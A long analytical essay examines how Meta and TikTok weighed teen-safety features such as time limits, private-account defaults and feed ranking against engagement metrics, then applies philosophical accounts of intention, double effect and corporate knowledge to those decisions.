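24 salaries are a trivial expense for a company of Meta's size, so competing priorities explain these refusals better than cost does. Without a reply to Clegg, we can't tell whether Zuckerberg doubted his case or cared more about something else. Jayakumar testified that a lack of resources slowed work on harmful collections of posts even where her team had solutions available.

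### Time limits and reminders

Both companies offered tools to help teenagers limit their time on the apps. Meta's first tool showed people how long they had spent on its apps. By March 2020, employees had discovered that it measured the time incorrectly. They considered withdrawing it but left it up, partly because it gave them credibility with outside mental health partners.

In 2021 a team at Meta developed Take a Break, a reminder to stop after 20 minutes. Research had shown that users rarely look through their settings, so the team wanted to test turning the reminder on by default for new teenage users. Their managers refused to allow the test on the grounds that a protective default was a "one-way door", because the company would look bad if it later turned the protection off. The team also planned to disregard any version that caused a material fall in "ecosystem metrics", Meta's term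 for measures of growth, engagement and revenue.

Meta launched Take a Break as an option that users had to find and switch on. It had predicted that fewer than 1% of teenagers would use it, and the recorded adoption rate was 0.45%. In a blog post on 7 December 2021, the day before he testified to Congress, Mosseri wrote that more than 90% of teenagers who set the reminders kept them on. SBS reports that when a questioner later asked him about an adoption rate of 1 or 2%, he admitted that Meta had not disclosed it. At 0.45%, 45 of every 10,000 users would turn the reminders on and about 41 would keep them on, so the 90% figure was accurate but nearly useless for judging how many teenagers the feature reached. Mosseri called the adoption rate disappointingly low and said that Meta later switched the reminders on by default in Teen Accounts.

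In 2023, Meta added optional daily limits for teenagers and prompts to take time away from its apps. It also launched Quiet Mode, which holds back notifications, six years after staff first proposed something like it. A former employee who worked on Quiet Mode testified that Meta made it less protective of teenagers because of worries about growth and usage. Quiet Mode was also optional, and 0.26% of Instagram users turned it on.

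In March 2023, TikTok gave every teenager a 60-minute limit by default, though a teenager who reached it could continue by entering a four-digit code. Fortune (2023) reports that teenagers who opted out would get weekly summaries of their screen time and a prompt to set their own limit. Parents could already set limits from 40 minutes to two hours a day, according to Michigan Public (2024).

In TikTok's test, the limit cut teenagers' use by only a minute and a half a day, or 1.4%. This weakens one of the lawyers' arguments against Meta, in which they suggest that Take a Break would have worked much better as a default. TikTok's limit was a default, but it had little effect because teenagers could dismiss it in seconds. Unlike a private account, which protects its owner without any further decision from her, a reminder works only if she stops scrolling each time it appears.

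TikTok did not aim for a large reduction in teenagers' use of the app. Kentucky's complaint, quoted by Louisville Public Media (2024), says the company judged its tool for limiting teenagers' screen time by three "success metrics", starting with public trust gained through media coverage. None of them was the time teenagers spent on the app. ABC News reports that, according to the complaint, TikTok planned to "revisit the design" if the tool cut teenagers' use by more than 10%, or about 11 minutes a day. If the complaint describes the plan fairly, TikTok was prepared to weaken the tool if it exceeded that limit. The state's lawyers also say that TikTok did not try to strengthen the tool when it had little effect.

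TikTok deliberately chose a soft limit on teenagers' screen time. In late 2022 its government relations team wanted a new screen-time feature quickly, to relieve pressure from American and European politicians over addiction. The Trust and Safety team proposed a hard cap on teenagers' use, but government relations argued for a default that "[t]eens can turn off". The company had also set a maximum loss of user time for all such projects, though the public copy of the brief omits the figure. When use fell in a test, executives asked by how much. One explanation on record for their question is that "even a few minutes fewer means fewer ads".

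TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, has shown that harder limits are technically possible. Since 2021, Douyin, its Chinese version of the app, has limited verified users under 14 to 40 minutes a day and shut them out between 10pm and 6am. According to an internal document, Douyin focused on addiction while TikTok focused on "agency", or users' ability to decide for themselves. That could be a sincere principle that many adults would share, but it applies less easily to teenagers who say they can't stop. In TikTok's own focus groups, half of the teenagers wanted a tool that would keep them from ignoring a limit.

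TikTok also considered switching notifications off by default during school hours, and staff acknowledged that notifications could interfere with study. Internal analysts forecast that this would reduce daily users (the figure is again blacked out), and the company left notifications on. The only reason an employee gave was "the priority". The following year, in 2022, TikTok Now began asking users to take a photo within three minutes of an alert, and some of those alerts reached teenagers in class. Trust and Safety staff had wanted to restrict the feature to adults, but one employee said its appeal to people under 18 was "the whole point".

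### Recommendations of harmful material

None of these changes would have altered what the feeds maximise. The school districts' lawyers also allege that Meta knew its engagement-based ranking sent more harmful material to teenagers and kept using it.

There is good evidence that Meta kept ranking posts for engagement after the findings. Its own algorithm expert did not dispute that its ranking systems have engagement objectives. One employee wrote that Instagram ranked posts differently for teenagers to "squeeze even more sessions out of them". In 2024 another joked about having to tell the public that Facebook ranked children's feeds by what made the children consume the most posts.

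The evidence that Meta recognised the harm is less clear. Employees wrote that optimising for sessions distributed more harm to teenagers. But one complained that ranking kept showing teenagers suicide and self-injury content "and nobody has noticed". Another thought Meta's leaders must be reading different lawsuits, since staff were plainly optimising teenagers' feeds for engagement. These messages suggest that some people who worked on ranking understood the problem and thought their superiors did not.

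The most direct alternative was a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. Teenagers had told Meta repeatedly that they wanted one. A researcher who suggested it testified that colleagues laughed the first time and said it would lower engagement. They were surely right, since introducing a ranked feed had led Facebook users to spend 40% more time in the app each day. If going back simply reversed that gain, time spent would drop by about 29%, a hundred times the loss from hiding likes. In their discussion of the algorithm, the lawyers cite no launch review at which an executive weighed that loss against harm to teenagers, so Meta seems to have dropped the idea before it reached that stage.

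A less drastic alternative was "listwise optimisation", which scores a whole selection of posts and can penalise it for being too narrow. Meta's system scores each post separately, so it can fill a girl's screen with dieting tips that each follow the rules but together are bad for her. Meta employees knew that Chinese companies had used listwise optimisation successfully. Jayakumar testified that the problem remained unsolved largely because it was difficult to make any safety change that might noticeably affect growth or daily use.

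Another team built a tool to detect posts likely to make people compare their appearance unfavourably with others'. For one teenager in ten, such posts made up 57% of the recommendations on the Explore page. With the tool, Meta could have stopped recommending them to teenagers at high risk. A witness testified that Mosseri did not approve it, and that a data scientist and a data engineer on the project resigned. The lawyers quote no reason for his decision. One plausible reason is that the tool would have caught much harmless fashion and fitness content, but this is a guess.

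Meta had a guardrail for harmful content, but it was looser for teenagers than for users in general. According to a technical document, Meta allowed a change to the ranking algorithm to worsen a safety measure by up to 0.24% for teenagers, compared with 0.1% for users in general. Meta's expert conceded that it was "intuitively plausible" to read this as less protective than it should be. The looser limit might have a statistical explanation, since measurements on a smaller group vary more by chance and a strict limit would produce more false alarms. If so, Meta could have run longer tests on teenagers instead of loosening the limit.

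TikTok changed its recommendations after some delay. In early 2020 outside experts warned it that feeds full of similar videos were worsening body-image problems and could spread suicidal behaviour. TikTok could identify users caught in such feeds, but management "deprioritized" the work and took resources away from it. After the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 on how quickly TikTok filled feeds with depression and eating-disorder videos, advertisers threatened to leave. An executive then proposed adding "some diversity" to feeds, "but not too much", because users would leave if they became too varied.

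TikTok made the change in 2022, with a limit on how much it could reduce the time users spent on the app. The public copy of the brief omits both the limit and the change's measured effectiveness, so outsiders can't judge whether TikTok gave up a little of that time or a lot. According to an internal document, US users could still easily fall into a feed of suicide and self-harm videos. The lawyers infer from the timing that TikTok ignored these videos because the Journal had not reported on them. TikTok also added a button that resets a feed, although an employee objected that a 15-year-old "shouldn't have to" rescue herself. It offered a non-personalised feed only in Europe, because offering one to Americans would reduce advertising revenue.

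### Refusals for other reasons

Some of the recorded reasons would be sensible at any company. In 2020 Mosseri refused to support asking existing Instagram users for their age because he considered it intrusive data collection. The following year, Meta required those users to provide a birth date. His concern about privacy may have been sincere, but the company was less consistent about it than he was. Another document lists "potential revenue impact" as the reason for not using identity checks to find teenagers, but Meta used such checks in the European Union to stop adults from posing as teenagers to avoid advertisements.

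In 2021 product managers also considered letting software automatically remove more images that it flagged as possible child sexual abuse. They decided against it because of the risk of false positives, the severe penalties for wrongly accused users and a shortage of staff to hear appeals. These problems would have harmed innocent people. The lawyers reply that Meta could have hired more appeals staff, which would have fixed the shortage and partly addressed the other two problems.

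### Changes that cost the companies something

The first contrary example is Facebook's 2018 feed change, which Zuckerberg made even though he expected people to spend less time on the site. It hurt the business less than he had warned, but nobody could have been sure of that when he announced it.

For Instagram, the clearest examples are the private default of 2021, which reduced teenagers' engagement, and Teen Accounts. Meta says that Teen Accounts also limit what teenagers see, and that users under 16 can't loosen the settings without a parent's permission. These restrictions are much stronger than the optional tools that almost nobody used. The school districts' lawyers couldn't investigate how well Teen Accounts work because the court deadline for collecting evidence came too early. Their main criticism is that the protection depends on age, and Meta itself estimated that at least 30%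 to 40% of teenagers had registered as adults. Meta's list of safety work also includes suicide-prevention tools from 2017 and resources from 2020 for people who search for suicide or self-injury content, but neither threatened engagement much.

TikTok had some protections in place before the 60-minute limit. It made accounts private by default for users aged 13 to 15 and disabled direct messages for those under 16. This blocked all private messages from strangers, which Instagram did not do, though teenagers could get round the restrictions by lying about their age. In three months of 2024, TikTok deleted more than 21 million accounts belonging to children under 13. This was a large sacrifice for a company that tracks daily users, but it came while Congress was threatening to ban the app and after TikTok had declined for years to use its age-prediction software to find such accounts.

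Outside pressure preceded many of the changes. TikTok staff had orders to finish its parental tools by 23 March 2023, the day its chief executive, Shou Chew, was to testify to Congress. The timing suggests that the findings alone were often not enough to prompt changes, though a feature released for a hearing can still protect children, and public companies should probably respond to Congress. After Forbes exposed the sexual exploitation of children on TikTok's live-streaming service, the employee who had led the internal investigation said the article contained nothing her team didn't already know. She thought it might be "a good thing" because it put pressure on leaders to do what she had been recommending for months.

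The table sorts the main cases by outcome, using the reasons recorded at the time. A harm counts as fixed if the company blocked its source for users who gave their real age.

| Outcome | Case | Estimated cost | Recorded reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm fixed | TikTok: private messages to users under 16 | Not published | Not published |
| Fix delayed | Instagram: private accounts, recommended 2019, partly launched 2021, extended to existing teenagers 2024 | 1.5 million monthly teenage users a year; later, 2.2% of daily teenage users within five years | Growth |
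| Fix delayed | TikTok: more varied recommendations, after warnings in 2020, partly launched 2022 | Redacted | Low priority, until advertisers objected |
| Fix delayed | Instagram: asking existing users for their age, refused 2020, compulsory 2021 | Not published | Privacy |
| Refused because of the metric | Instagram: hidden likes as the default | 1% of advertising revenue; 0.29% of time spent | Effect on metrics, and a demand for stronger evidence |
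| Refused because of the metric | Instagram: permanent ban on cosmetic-surgery filters | No figure | Growth and competition, among other considerations |
| Refused because of the metric | Instagram: testing Take a Break as a default | Never tested | Fear of a permanent loss of engagement or revenue |
| Refused because of the metric | Meta: chronological feed as the default | Ranking had added 40% to time spent on Facebook | Lower engagement |
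| Refused because of the metric | TikTok: hard limit on teenagers' daily use | Redacted | Time spent; also users' "agency" |
| Refused because of the metric | TikTok: no notifications in school hours | Redacted fall in daily users | Business priority |
| Refused for another stated reason | Instagram: more safety engineers, 2017 | 13 engineers | More urgent problems on Facebook |
| Refused for another stated reason | Meta: more automatic removal of suspected child abuse images, 2021 | More appeals staff | False positives and harsh penalties |
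| Refused with no recorded reason | Meta: Clegg's requests for well-being staff, 2021 | No figure | None |
| Refused with no recorded reason | Instagram: tool to detect posts that prompt appearance comparison | No figure | None |

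## Does foreseeing a harm amount to intending it?

In 2020 Meta decided against private accounts for new teenage users, although by one internal estimate this would have prevented millions of unwanted interactions a day. Anyone who made that decision and believed the estimate expected the interactions to continue. It would be odd to say that such a person wanted strangers to pester teenagers, or that the result was an accident. Philosophers disagree about whether people intend results they expect but do not seek.

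### Bentham and Sidgwick

Jeremy Bentham, the English utilitarian, drew a basic distinction in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*. A consequence is directly intentional, in his terms, if the prospect of producing it helped to move the person to act. It is obliquely intentional if the person thought it likely but that prospect played no part in moving him. Bentham's example is the death of William II of England, whom Sir Walter Tyrrel shot during a stag hunt. He varies what Tyrrel might have had in mind:

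- Tyrrel never thought of the king's death, or saw no danger of it. The killing was unintentional.
- He aimed at a stag and shot even though he saw that he was as likely to kill the king. The killing was obliquely intentional.
- He shot the king in order to rob the body. The killing was directly intentional, but only as a means.
- He shot the king out of hatred. The killing was directly intentional and was also his end.

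Oblique intention doesn't require certainty, since Tyrrel sees only an even chance of killing the king in the second version. If Instagram was worsening girls' body image, an executive who thought this likely and carried on would obliquely intend the harm, even without proof. An executive who sincerely disbelieved a credible warning might be careless, but she would not obliquely intend the harm, because Bentham's test concerns what the person thought likely.

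Henry Sidgwick, a later utilitarian, used "intention" more broadly. In *Methods of Ethics*, he proposed that in exact moral or legal discussion the word should cover every consequence that a person foresees as certain or probable. He reasoned that nobody can escape responsibility for a foreseen bad result by pleading that he did not desire it. Such results, he wrote, are "clearly chosen or willed by us". He used a separate word, "motive", for what the person desires. A man who commits perjury to save his father's life has a wrong intention and a good motive. In Sidgwick's terms, executives who expected the unwanted messages to continue intended them, and their motive was growth.

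Sidgwick accepted that people usually mean desired consequences when they talk about intentions, so he was partly recommending a definition. His point about responsibility doesn't really depend on that definition. We hold a driver responsible for a crash he caused while texting without claiming that he intended to crash.

### Anscombe and double effect

Anscombe (1958), in *Modern Moral Philosophy*, called Sidgwick's definition of intention "obviously incorrect" but thought his view that people are equally responsible for foreseen and intended effects did more damage. She imagines a man who has a duty to support a child but must either do something disgraceful or go to prison, where he couldn't provide that support. If Sidgwick is right, going to prison is as bad in this respect as abandoning the child on purpose, so the man may conclude that the disgraceful act is the lesser evil and do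 it. Anscombe thinks a decent man shouldn't reason this way.

Anscombe's other objection bears more directly on Meta and TikTok. If we judge people only by the consequences they expected, someone who does a disgraceful thing can escape blame for the results by showing that he failed to foresee them. A company that expected to be judged this way would have a reason to stop doing research. Anscombe held that people are responsible for the bad consequences of their bad actions, but not of their good ones. That removes the reward for ignorance, but a company's responsibility then depends on whether tuning a feed to hold teenagers' attention is a bad action, which is much of what people are arguing about.

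Cremaschi argues in *Anscombe on Consequentialism and Absolute Prohibitions* that Anscombe misunderstood the history of utilitarianism. Sidgwick's thesis was less of a break than she suggests, since Bentham had already counted likely results as obliquely intentional. But the example of the child doesn't depend on who held the view first.

The distinction Anscombe defends is central to the doctrine of double effect, which Catholic philosophers developed from Thomas Aquinas's discussion of self-defence. Under this doctrine, a person may sometimes cause a harm as a side effect of doing good, even if causing it as a means would be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* sets out the traditional conditions. The act must be good or neutral in itself, the person must not intend the bad effect, the bad effect must not be the means to the good one, and the good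 must be weighty enough to justify the harm. The entry adds that a plausible version also requires people to look for less harmful alternatives. It cites Michael Walzer's argument that those who cause harm as a side effect must accept some extra risk, or forgo some benefit, to reduce it.

A lack of intent is not enough to excuse a foreseen harm. A doctor who knowingly gave a patient a lethal dose of morphine for kidney stone pain might want only to relieve the pain, but relieving it would not justify the death.

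Meta's best defense under the doctrine would be that Instagram connects friends and comforts lonely teenagers, and that any damage to body image is a regrettable side effect. This defense is weaker for unwanted contact. Meta rejected private accounts to avoid a small predicted loss of teenage users, so it seems to have failed Walzer's condition, even if nobody there intended any teenager to be harmed.

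### Bratman's tests and his two bombers

Executives can always deny that they intended a harm, so a test that doesn't depend on their word would help. Michael Bratman, a philosopher at Stanford, identifies intentions by their role in planning. In *Moore on Intention and Volition*, he uses the example of his own plan to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. Because of this plan, he has to work out how to get to the airport. He can't take the afternoon limousine, because he also plans to meet a friend that afternoon. When the time comes, he looks for a cab, and if he misses one, he looks for another.

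From these roles we can extract three tests of whether someone intends a result:

- Does she look for ways to bring it about?
- Does she reject other plans because they would prevent it?
- If it fails to happen, does she adjust what she is doing so that it will?

Bratman borrows an example from the philosopher Gilbert Harman in which you squeeze your car into a tight space, knowing that you will scratch Bratman's car. Bratman thinks you scratch it intentionally, because you knew and went ahead, but you need not have intended to scratch it. If you had somehow missed, "you would not come back with sandpaper". This conflicts with a natural assumption, which Bratman describes in *Two Faces of Intention*, that if I start my car intentionally, I must intend to start it. Likewise, the accusation "Meta intentionally harmed teenagers" could be true if Meta knew it would harm them and went ahead, even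 if nobody at Meta intended the harm.

Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* reproduces Bratman's best-known example from one of his books. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school, killing the children and terrorising the enemy population. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant, knowing that the blast will also destroy the school next door and kill the children inside. He has worried a lot about this and decided that destroying the plant is worth it.

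The three tests separate Terror Bomber from Strategic Bomber. Terror Bomber has to find out when the children will be in class. He would reject any plan that gave the school time to evacuate, and if the children survived, he would have a reason to send another plane. Strategic Bomber has no reason to do any of this. If the school were closed that day, he would be relieved, and his mission would still succeed. Bratman offers the distinction as common-sense psychology and says one can accept it without thinking it matters much morally.

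Di Nucci objects in *Strategic Bombing, Causal Beliefs, and Double Effect* that the story omits the bombers' beliefs about causes. If Terror Bomber agrees with Strategic Bomber about what each raid would achieve, it is unclear why he chooses to kill children. That choice could explain why we condemn him, with no need for double effect. Similarly, if an executive increased use by making the app hard to leave, but believed that better videos would have worked as well, we need not decide what she intended before condemning her for preferring the harmful method.

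### Applying the tests to the feed

These are tests for people who make plans, and it is a separate question whether a company has intentions beyond those of its executives.

Depression and poor body image look like side effects. Nothing in the published record shows anyone at Meta looking for ways to make girls unhappy. Meta rejected changes that might have helped, but the recorded reasons were mostly about growth and engagement. The second test requires that someone reject a plan because it would prevent the harm. On the third test, if a survey found that girls felt much better about their bodies while time spent stayed the same, it is hard to imagine executives seeing this as a problem, since time spent can rise without anyone feeling worse.

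The ranking system complicates this a little because it constantly makes adjustments that resemble the one in the third test. It shows a girl more pictures of thin women if she lingers on them and fewer if she loses interest. But it responds to how long she looks and doesn't measure her sadness. Bratman says that when you open a window, something in your nervous system may represent your arm's movement and correct it as you go. He argues that this need not be an intention, because it need not have any place in your plans. Similarly, the system's corrections don't establish what the executives intended. They are better evidence of what the executives had reason to expect, if they understood how the system worked.

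Unwanted contact is also a side effect under these tests. If every predator left Instagram and growth continued, the growth team would presumably welcome it. Meta had firmer knowledge of this harm than of depression, but that does not make the harm one of its aims.

Compulsive use is harder to classify because it adds directly to time spent. If a teenager wants to stop scrolling but carries on for another 20 minutes, those minutes count toward the total the company is trying to raise.

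On the first test, there is some evidence that companies looked for ways to make use habitual. TikTok measured its "habit moment", and a Meta employee wrote about ranking posts to "squeeze even more sessions" out of teenagers. But many habits are harmless, and the quoted passages from both companies' documents don't show staff looking for ways to keep teenagers scrolling against their will.

The closest match for the other two tests is Kentucky's allegation that TikTok was prepared to redesign its screen-time tool if teenagers' use fell too far. Teenagers could easily dismiss the tool's reminder, so they were probably willing to give up the minutes it removed. If TikTok would have weakened the tool to get those minutes back, it was prepared to protect use that teenagers didn't much want.

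TikTok could reply that it intended teenagers to spend time on the app and that the compulsion was incidental. If it could replace every unwanted minute with one that the teenager enjoyed, it would show just as many advertisements and probably face fewer lawsuits, so it would have no reason to bring the compulsion back. The employee who described parents' complaints about addiction as "a good thing for the platform" may have disagreed, but may have meant only that heavy use was good for business.

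### How finely can someone describe the means?

Terror Bomber could give the same reply. Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993), in *Quinn on Double Effect*, recount Jonathan Bennett's argument that Terror Bomber needs the civilians only to seem dead until the war ends. If they came back to life afterwards, his plan would still have worked. So perhaps he intends only their seeming deaths, and their real deaths are a side effect.

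In Philippa Foot's example, floodwater is rising in a cave, and a party of explorers can't get out because a fat man is stuck in the entrance. They blow him up with dynamite, then say they meant only to blast him out of the way, not to kill him. Foot thought defenders of double effect would be right to reject this excuse but would have considerable difficulty saying why. If they count anything very close to the means as intended, they need to say how close is close enough, which is known as the problem of closeness. If people intend only what their plan requires under the narrowest description, the doctrine becomes "limitlessly permissive" (McMahan 1994, *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*). Philosophers have proposed several solutions, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, none has clearly succeeded.

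We can reasonably judge the reply by whether the person could realistically have gotten the useful part without the harm. Terror Bomber can't make a school full of children seem dead without killing them, but a company can get people to spend more time on its feed by showing funnier videos or more posts from friends. "We wanted the minutes, not the compulsion" is therefore a more defensible claim about a whole feed than "we wanted the seeming deaths" is about a bombing.

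The claim can still be a poor one about a particular feature. Suppose a teenager spends an hour a day on an app, and a product team tests two changes that would each add six minutes. The first makes the app better at finding videos about her hobbies, and she is glad of five of the extra minutes. The second sends her a notification at midnight, and five of the extra minutes come after she has decided to stop. The team knows this from surveys and launches the second change to meet its target. It can truthfully say that it would have been just as happy with six welcome minutes. But the notification added hardly any welcome minutes, so the unwanted ones were most of what the team was trying to get.

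To show that compulsive use was a means, critics therefore need evidence that a particular feature increased the time people spent on the app mainly by weakening their control, and that the people who launched it knew this. Instagram's late-night notifications come closest, because many teenagers with a problematic pattern of late-night use opened the app from them. But that doesn't show what the people responsible for the notifications knew when they set them up, or how many of those teenagers would have opened the app anyway.

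Even if a company intended the compulsion, it might not have intended everything that followed. Lost sleep is very closely tied to late-night use, because a girl who is scrolling at 2 a.m. is not asleep. But the company could be happy for her to do the same scrolling at four in the afternoon. Her bad marks are less closely tied to the late-night use than her lost sleep is.

### Using people and harming them incidentally

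Warren Quinn tried to avoid the problem of closeness by asking whether the agent uses the victim, so nobody has to decide whether the agent intended the harm itself. In harmful direct agency, as Fischer and colleagues quote him, the agent deliberately involves people in something to serve his purpose, and they are harmed at least partly as a result. In harmful indirect agency, he either intends no such involvement or intends one that doesn't contribute to their harm. Terror Bomber deliberately involves the children in an explosion, so Bennett's point about seeming deaths doesn't help him. Strategic Bomber doesn't need the children to be involved. In *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, Quinn (1989) argues that direct agency is harder to justify because it adds to the harm an offensive "presumption that the victim is available for one's purposes".

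For depression, this gives a different answer from Bratman's tests. Meta wants a girl to scroll because it sells her attention to advertisers. If the scrolling makes her feel worse about her body, the harm comes from the activity Meta wanted from her. That looks like direct agency, even though her unhappiness is of no use to Meta. Unwanted contact could also count as direct agency, since a public account helps Instagram grow partly by letting strangers find her. The agency would clearly be indirect if a girl without an account felt left out because her classmates had moved their social life onto Instagram, since Meta gets nothing from her.

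But on this reading, most businesses would be using their customers. A ski resort makes money by getting people onto its slopes, and some of them break their legs. Quinn dealt with this by restricting the distinction to cases where the agent violates someone's moral rights. Fischer and colleagues point out that without this restriction, a commander who sends troops into battle in a justified war would count as using them in the objectionable way.

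Critics of the companies therefore have to say which right a feed violates. Skiers know roughly how dangerous skiing is and agree to the risk. A 14-year-old who opens Instagram to look at her friends' photos has also agreed to something, but it is much less plausible that she agreed to the half-hour she spent scrolling after she tried to stop, or to risks that the company's researchers had studied and she had never heard of. On this approach, consent and disclosure probably matter more than whether anyone wanted her to be unhappy.

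Fischer and colleagues doubt that Quinn escapes the problem of closeness. In their example, Jack lies to get Sam to leave the library for a coffeehouse, so that he can ask Mary for a date. Sam dies on the way in a crash with a drunk driver. Jack used Sam, violated his right not to be deceived and contributed to his death. He therefore seems to fit Quinn's definition, although his offence was trivial and he foresaw no danger. Quinn could require the harm to come from the exact aspect of the plan that served the agent. That would clear Jack, who needed Sam to be out of the library but didn't need him to be on the road. But it would arguably also clear Terror Bomber, who needed his victims only to seem dead.

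Requiring foresight is another way to deal with Jack. *Three Cheers for Double Effect* (2014) defends a secular version of the doctrine that builds on Quinn's distinction and covers harms the agent foresees. If that version is right, it matters a great deal when a company learned of a harm. A feed could use the same teenagers in the same way throughout, but the objection would apply only once someone at the company foresaw the harm.

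### The chairman who did not care

Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, tested how people use the word "intentionally" in a case unusually close to this one. He randomly gave each of 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two stories. In both, a company's vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will increase profits and will also affect the environment, harming it in one story and helping it in the other. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme, and the predicted effect occurs.

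Of those who read about the harm, 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23% of those who read about the help said he had helped it intentionally. Knobe then tried a military version on 42 people, with a lieutenant who cares only about capturing a hill. When the lieutenant's order put soldiers in the line of fire, 77% said he had done so intentionally, compared with 30% when his order took them out of the line of fire. Later researchers have repeatedly found the same asymmetry with other stories. *The Folk Concept of Intentional Action* (Machery, 2008) describes pairs of stories in which the decision-maker knows about the side effect in both versions and only the nature of the effect changes.

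Knobe suggested that the asymmetry may come from blame. Across both experiments, on a scale from 0 to 6, people gave an average of 4.8 for blame in the harmful cases and 1.4 for praise in the helpful ones, and these ratings correlated with their answers about intention. A review, *The Knobe Effect*, divides the proposed explanations into those that appeal to people's concept of intentional action and those that don't. One explanation of the second kind is that people might avoid answering "not intentionally" because it would sound as if they were letting the chairman off. Replying to two critics, Adams and Steadman, Knobe notes that they accepted his result about ordinary language but had concerns about its interpretation.

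People may also see a harmful side effect as something accepted in exchange for a benefit. On this view, someone who knowingly makes that trade causes the harm intentionally, whereas the chairman who helps the environment gives up nothing in return. This explanation would naturally apply to a product launch in which staff had written down the expected harms.

The experiment shows how people judge such cases, but it doesn't settle what the chairman intended. His state of mind is much the same in both stories. He foresees the effect, is indifferent to it and wants the money. If intention is a state of mind, it is hard to see how he could have it in one story and lack it in the other. Knobe wrote that ordinary language is not "a court of final appeal". He also asked participants whether the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, not whether he intended to harm it. On Bratman's view someone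 can do the first without the second, so the 82% who said the harm was intentional may be right, and it may still be a side effect.

The result creates a difficulty for double effect. If people call a harm intentional partly because they already disapprove of it, they can't use the label as independent support for their disapproval. Someone who thinks Instagram is a menace will tend to describe harms as intentional that an admirer would tend to describe as side effects.

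The analogy with Meta is imperfect because the chairman says he doesn't care, whereas several Meta executives argued for safety changes. Respondents might judge more gently a chairman who worried but went ahead anyway, or they might think his worry made little difference.

### Going on after finding out

The chairman knew about the harm before he started, but social media companies say they did not. Suppose two companies launch identical feeds. The first knows at launch that its feed will make some teenagers seriously depressed, while the second finds out after three years and keeps running it. Is the second company less to blame than the first for the harm done in the fourth year?

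Continuing to run a product after learning that it causes harm may differ from launching it with that knowledge. Bratman points out that people who keep reconsidering their plans lose much of the benefit of planning, and a manager who reuses last year's target may not have made any decision about the harm. Changing an established product abruptly could also hurt some of the teenagers who already have friends and photos on it, a problem that doesn't arise if a company never launches the product.

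But these reasons don't excuse much for long. Bratman also says that plans are not irrevocable, and evidence that a product is hurting children is surely a good reason to reconsider one. The costs of change could justify a gradual correction, but they are a poor reason for making no correction at all. And a company that keeps revising its formula and targets is doing more than leaving an old decision alone. The duty to minimise harm also depends on a company's current options, so an innocent launch doesn't remove it. Once the second company has had a reasonable time to respond, its position seems very close to the first company's, except that it did not knowingly accept the harm during the first three years.

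People on both sides of the dispute about intention can agree that an accepted side effect can be as blameworthy as an intended harm. Sidgwick would agree. Anscombe kept the distinction between intending and foreseeing a harm, but she did not treat it as a general excuse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe*, she held that choosing to kill innocent people as a means is always murder, and that doing something else that one knows, as a statistical certainty, will kill innocent people may or may not be murder, depending on the details.

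Large platforms regularly face harms that are statistically certain. If a change to a feed seriously harms one user in 100,000, and ten million teenagers use it, the company should expect to seriously harm about 100 of them, without knowing which ones. Foreseeing this harm can't be enough to condemn the change, because the same reasoning would condemn anyone who builds a road. The seriousness of the harm, the good the change does and how easily the company could have avoided the harm also matter.

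Some philosophers, including T. M. Scanlon, go further and argue that an agent's intentions don't determine whether an act is permissible in the way that defenders of double effect suppose. They think intentions help explain what was wrong with the agent's reasoning. On this view, an executive who accepts 100 cases of serious depression for a 0.3% rise in the time users spend may act far worse than one who deliberately tricks a thousand teenagers into staying two more minutes, although only the second intends the harm.

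Intention still helps predict what each executive will do next. If a regulator bans the trick, the second will probably look for another. The first has no stake in the depression and may be glad to prevent it, as long as doing so reduces time spent by less than 0.3%.

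## When does an employee's finding become the company's knowledge?

Bratman's bombers and Knobe's chairman foresee the harm and make the decision themselves. In a large company, different people usually do these two things. A researcher at Instagram can find evidence that the app harms teenage girls, present it to 20 colleagues and change jobs, while the manager who sets the next target for time spent never hears of it. "Meta knew" may then mean only that somebody at Meta knew. Outsiders mostly learn what somebody knew from plaintiffs' lawyers, who can search millions of documents for the worst ones.

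### What senior decision-makers knew

On the simplest account, a company knows what the people who run it know. English criminal law long followed a version of this account. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), the House of Lords held that a supermarket manager was too junior for his failings to count as the company's own. The account suits questions about objectives, because the people who set an objective can choose it knowingly only if they know the relevant facts. Its weakness is that it rewards executives who arrange not to be told.

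Béjar's email of 5 October 2021 comes close to satisfying this account. The email went to people with authority over Instagram: Zuckerberg, Sandberg, Mosseri and Chris Cox, the head of product (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2023). They also had reason to take Béjar seriously, since he testified to the Senate that for six years his job had been to tell these executives about critical issues (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). Sandberg and Mosseri replied, so they had evidently seen the email. Zuckerberg didn't reply, so the evidence that he read it is weaker. *Hawley Questions Facebook Whistleblower on Big Tech’s Rampant Child Exploitation Problems*, from Senator Hawley's office, describes the executives as ignoring the findings. That is too strong for Mosseri, who met Béjar to discuss them, unless it means only that he failed to act.

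According to Ortutay, Béjar warned of a "critical gap" between how the company approached harm and how young users experienced it. His 16-year-old daughter had posted about cars, and a commenter told her to get back to the kitchen. The comment broke no rule, and Béjar told the executives that he didn't think more content review would solve the problem.

At the hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal contrasted the company's statement that bullying and harassment made up 0.08% of content with its own survey, which found that 11% of users aged 13 to 15 faced bullying on Instagram every week. Both figures can be true, because a teenager who sees 2,000 posts and comments a week would, at a rate of 0.08%, come across one or two that bully somebody. Executives who had read Béjar's email therefore had little excuse for treating the 0.08% figure as a measure of how many teenagers were having bad experiences.

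On this account, at least two of Meta's leaders knew by October 2021 that the company's usual measures missed much of what teenagers were going through, though not that the engagement target was responsible.

### Adding up what employees know

American courts have sometimes gone further. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by handing a teller several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000. The bank had a legal duty to report cash withdrawals of that size and didn't. The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what all its employees knew within the scope of their jobs. The jury convicted the bank on 31 counts. The appeals court approved the instruction, reasoning that companies divide their work, and the knowledge that goes with it, into small pieces.

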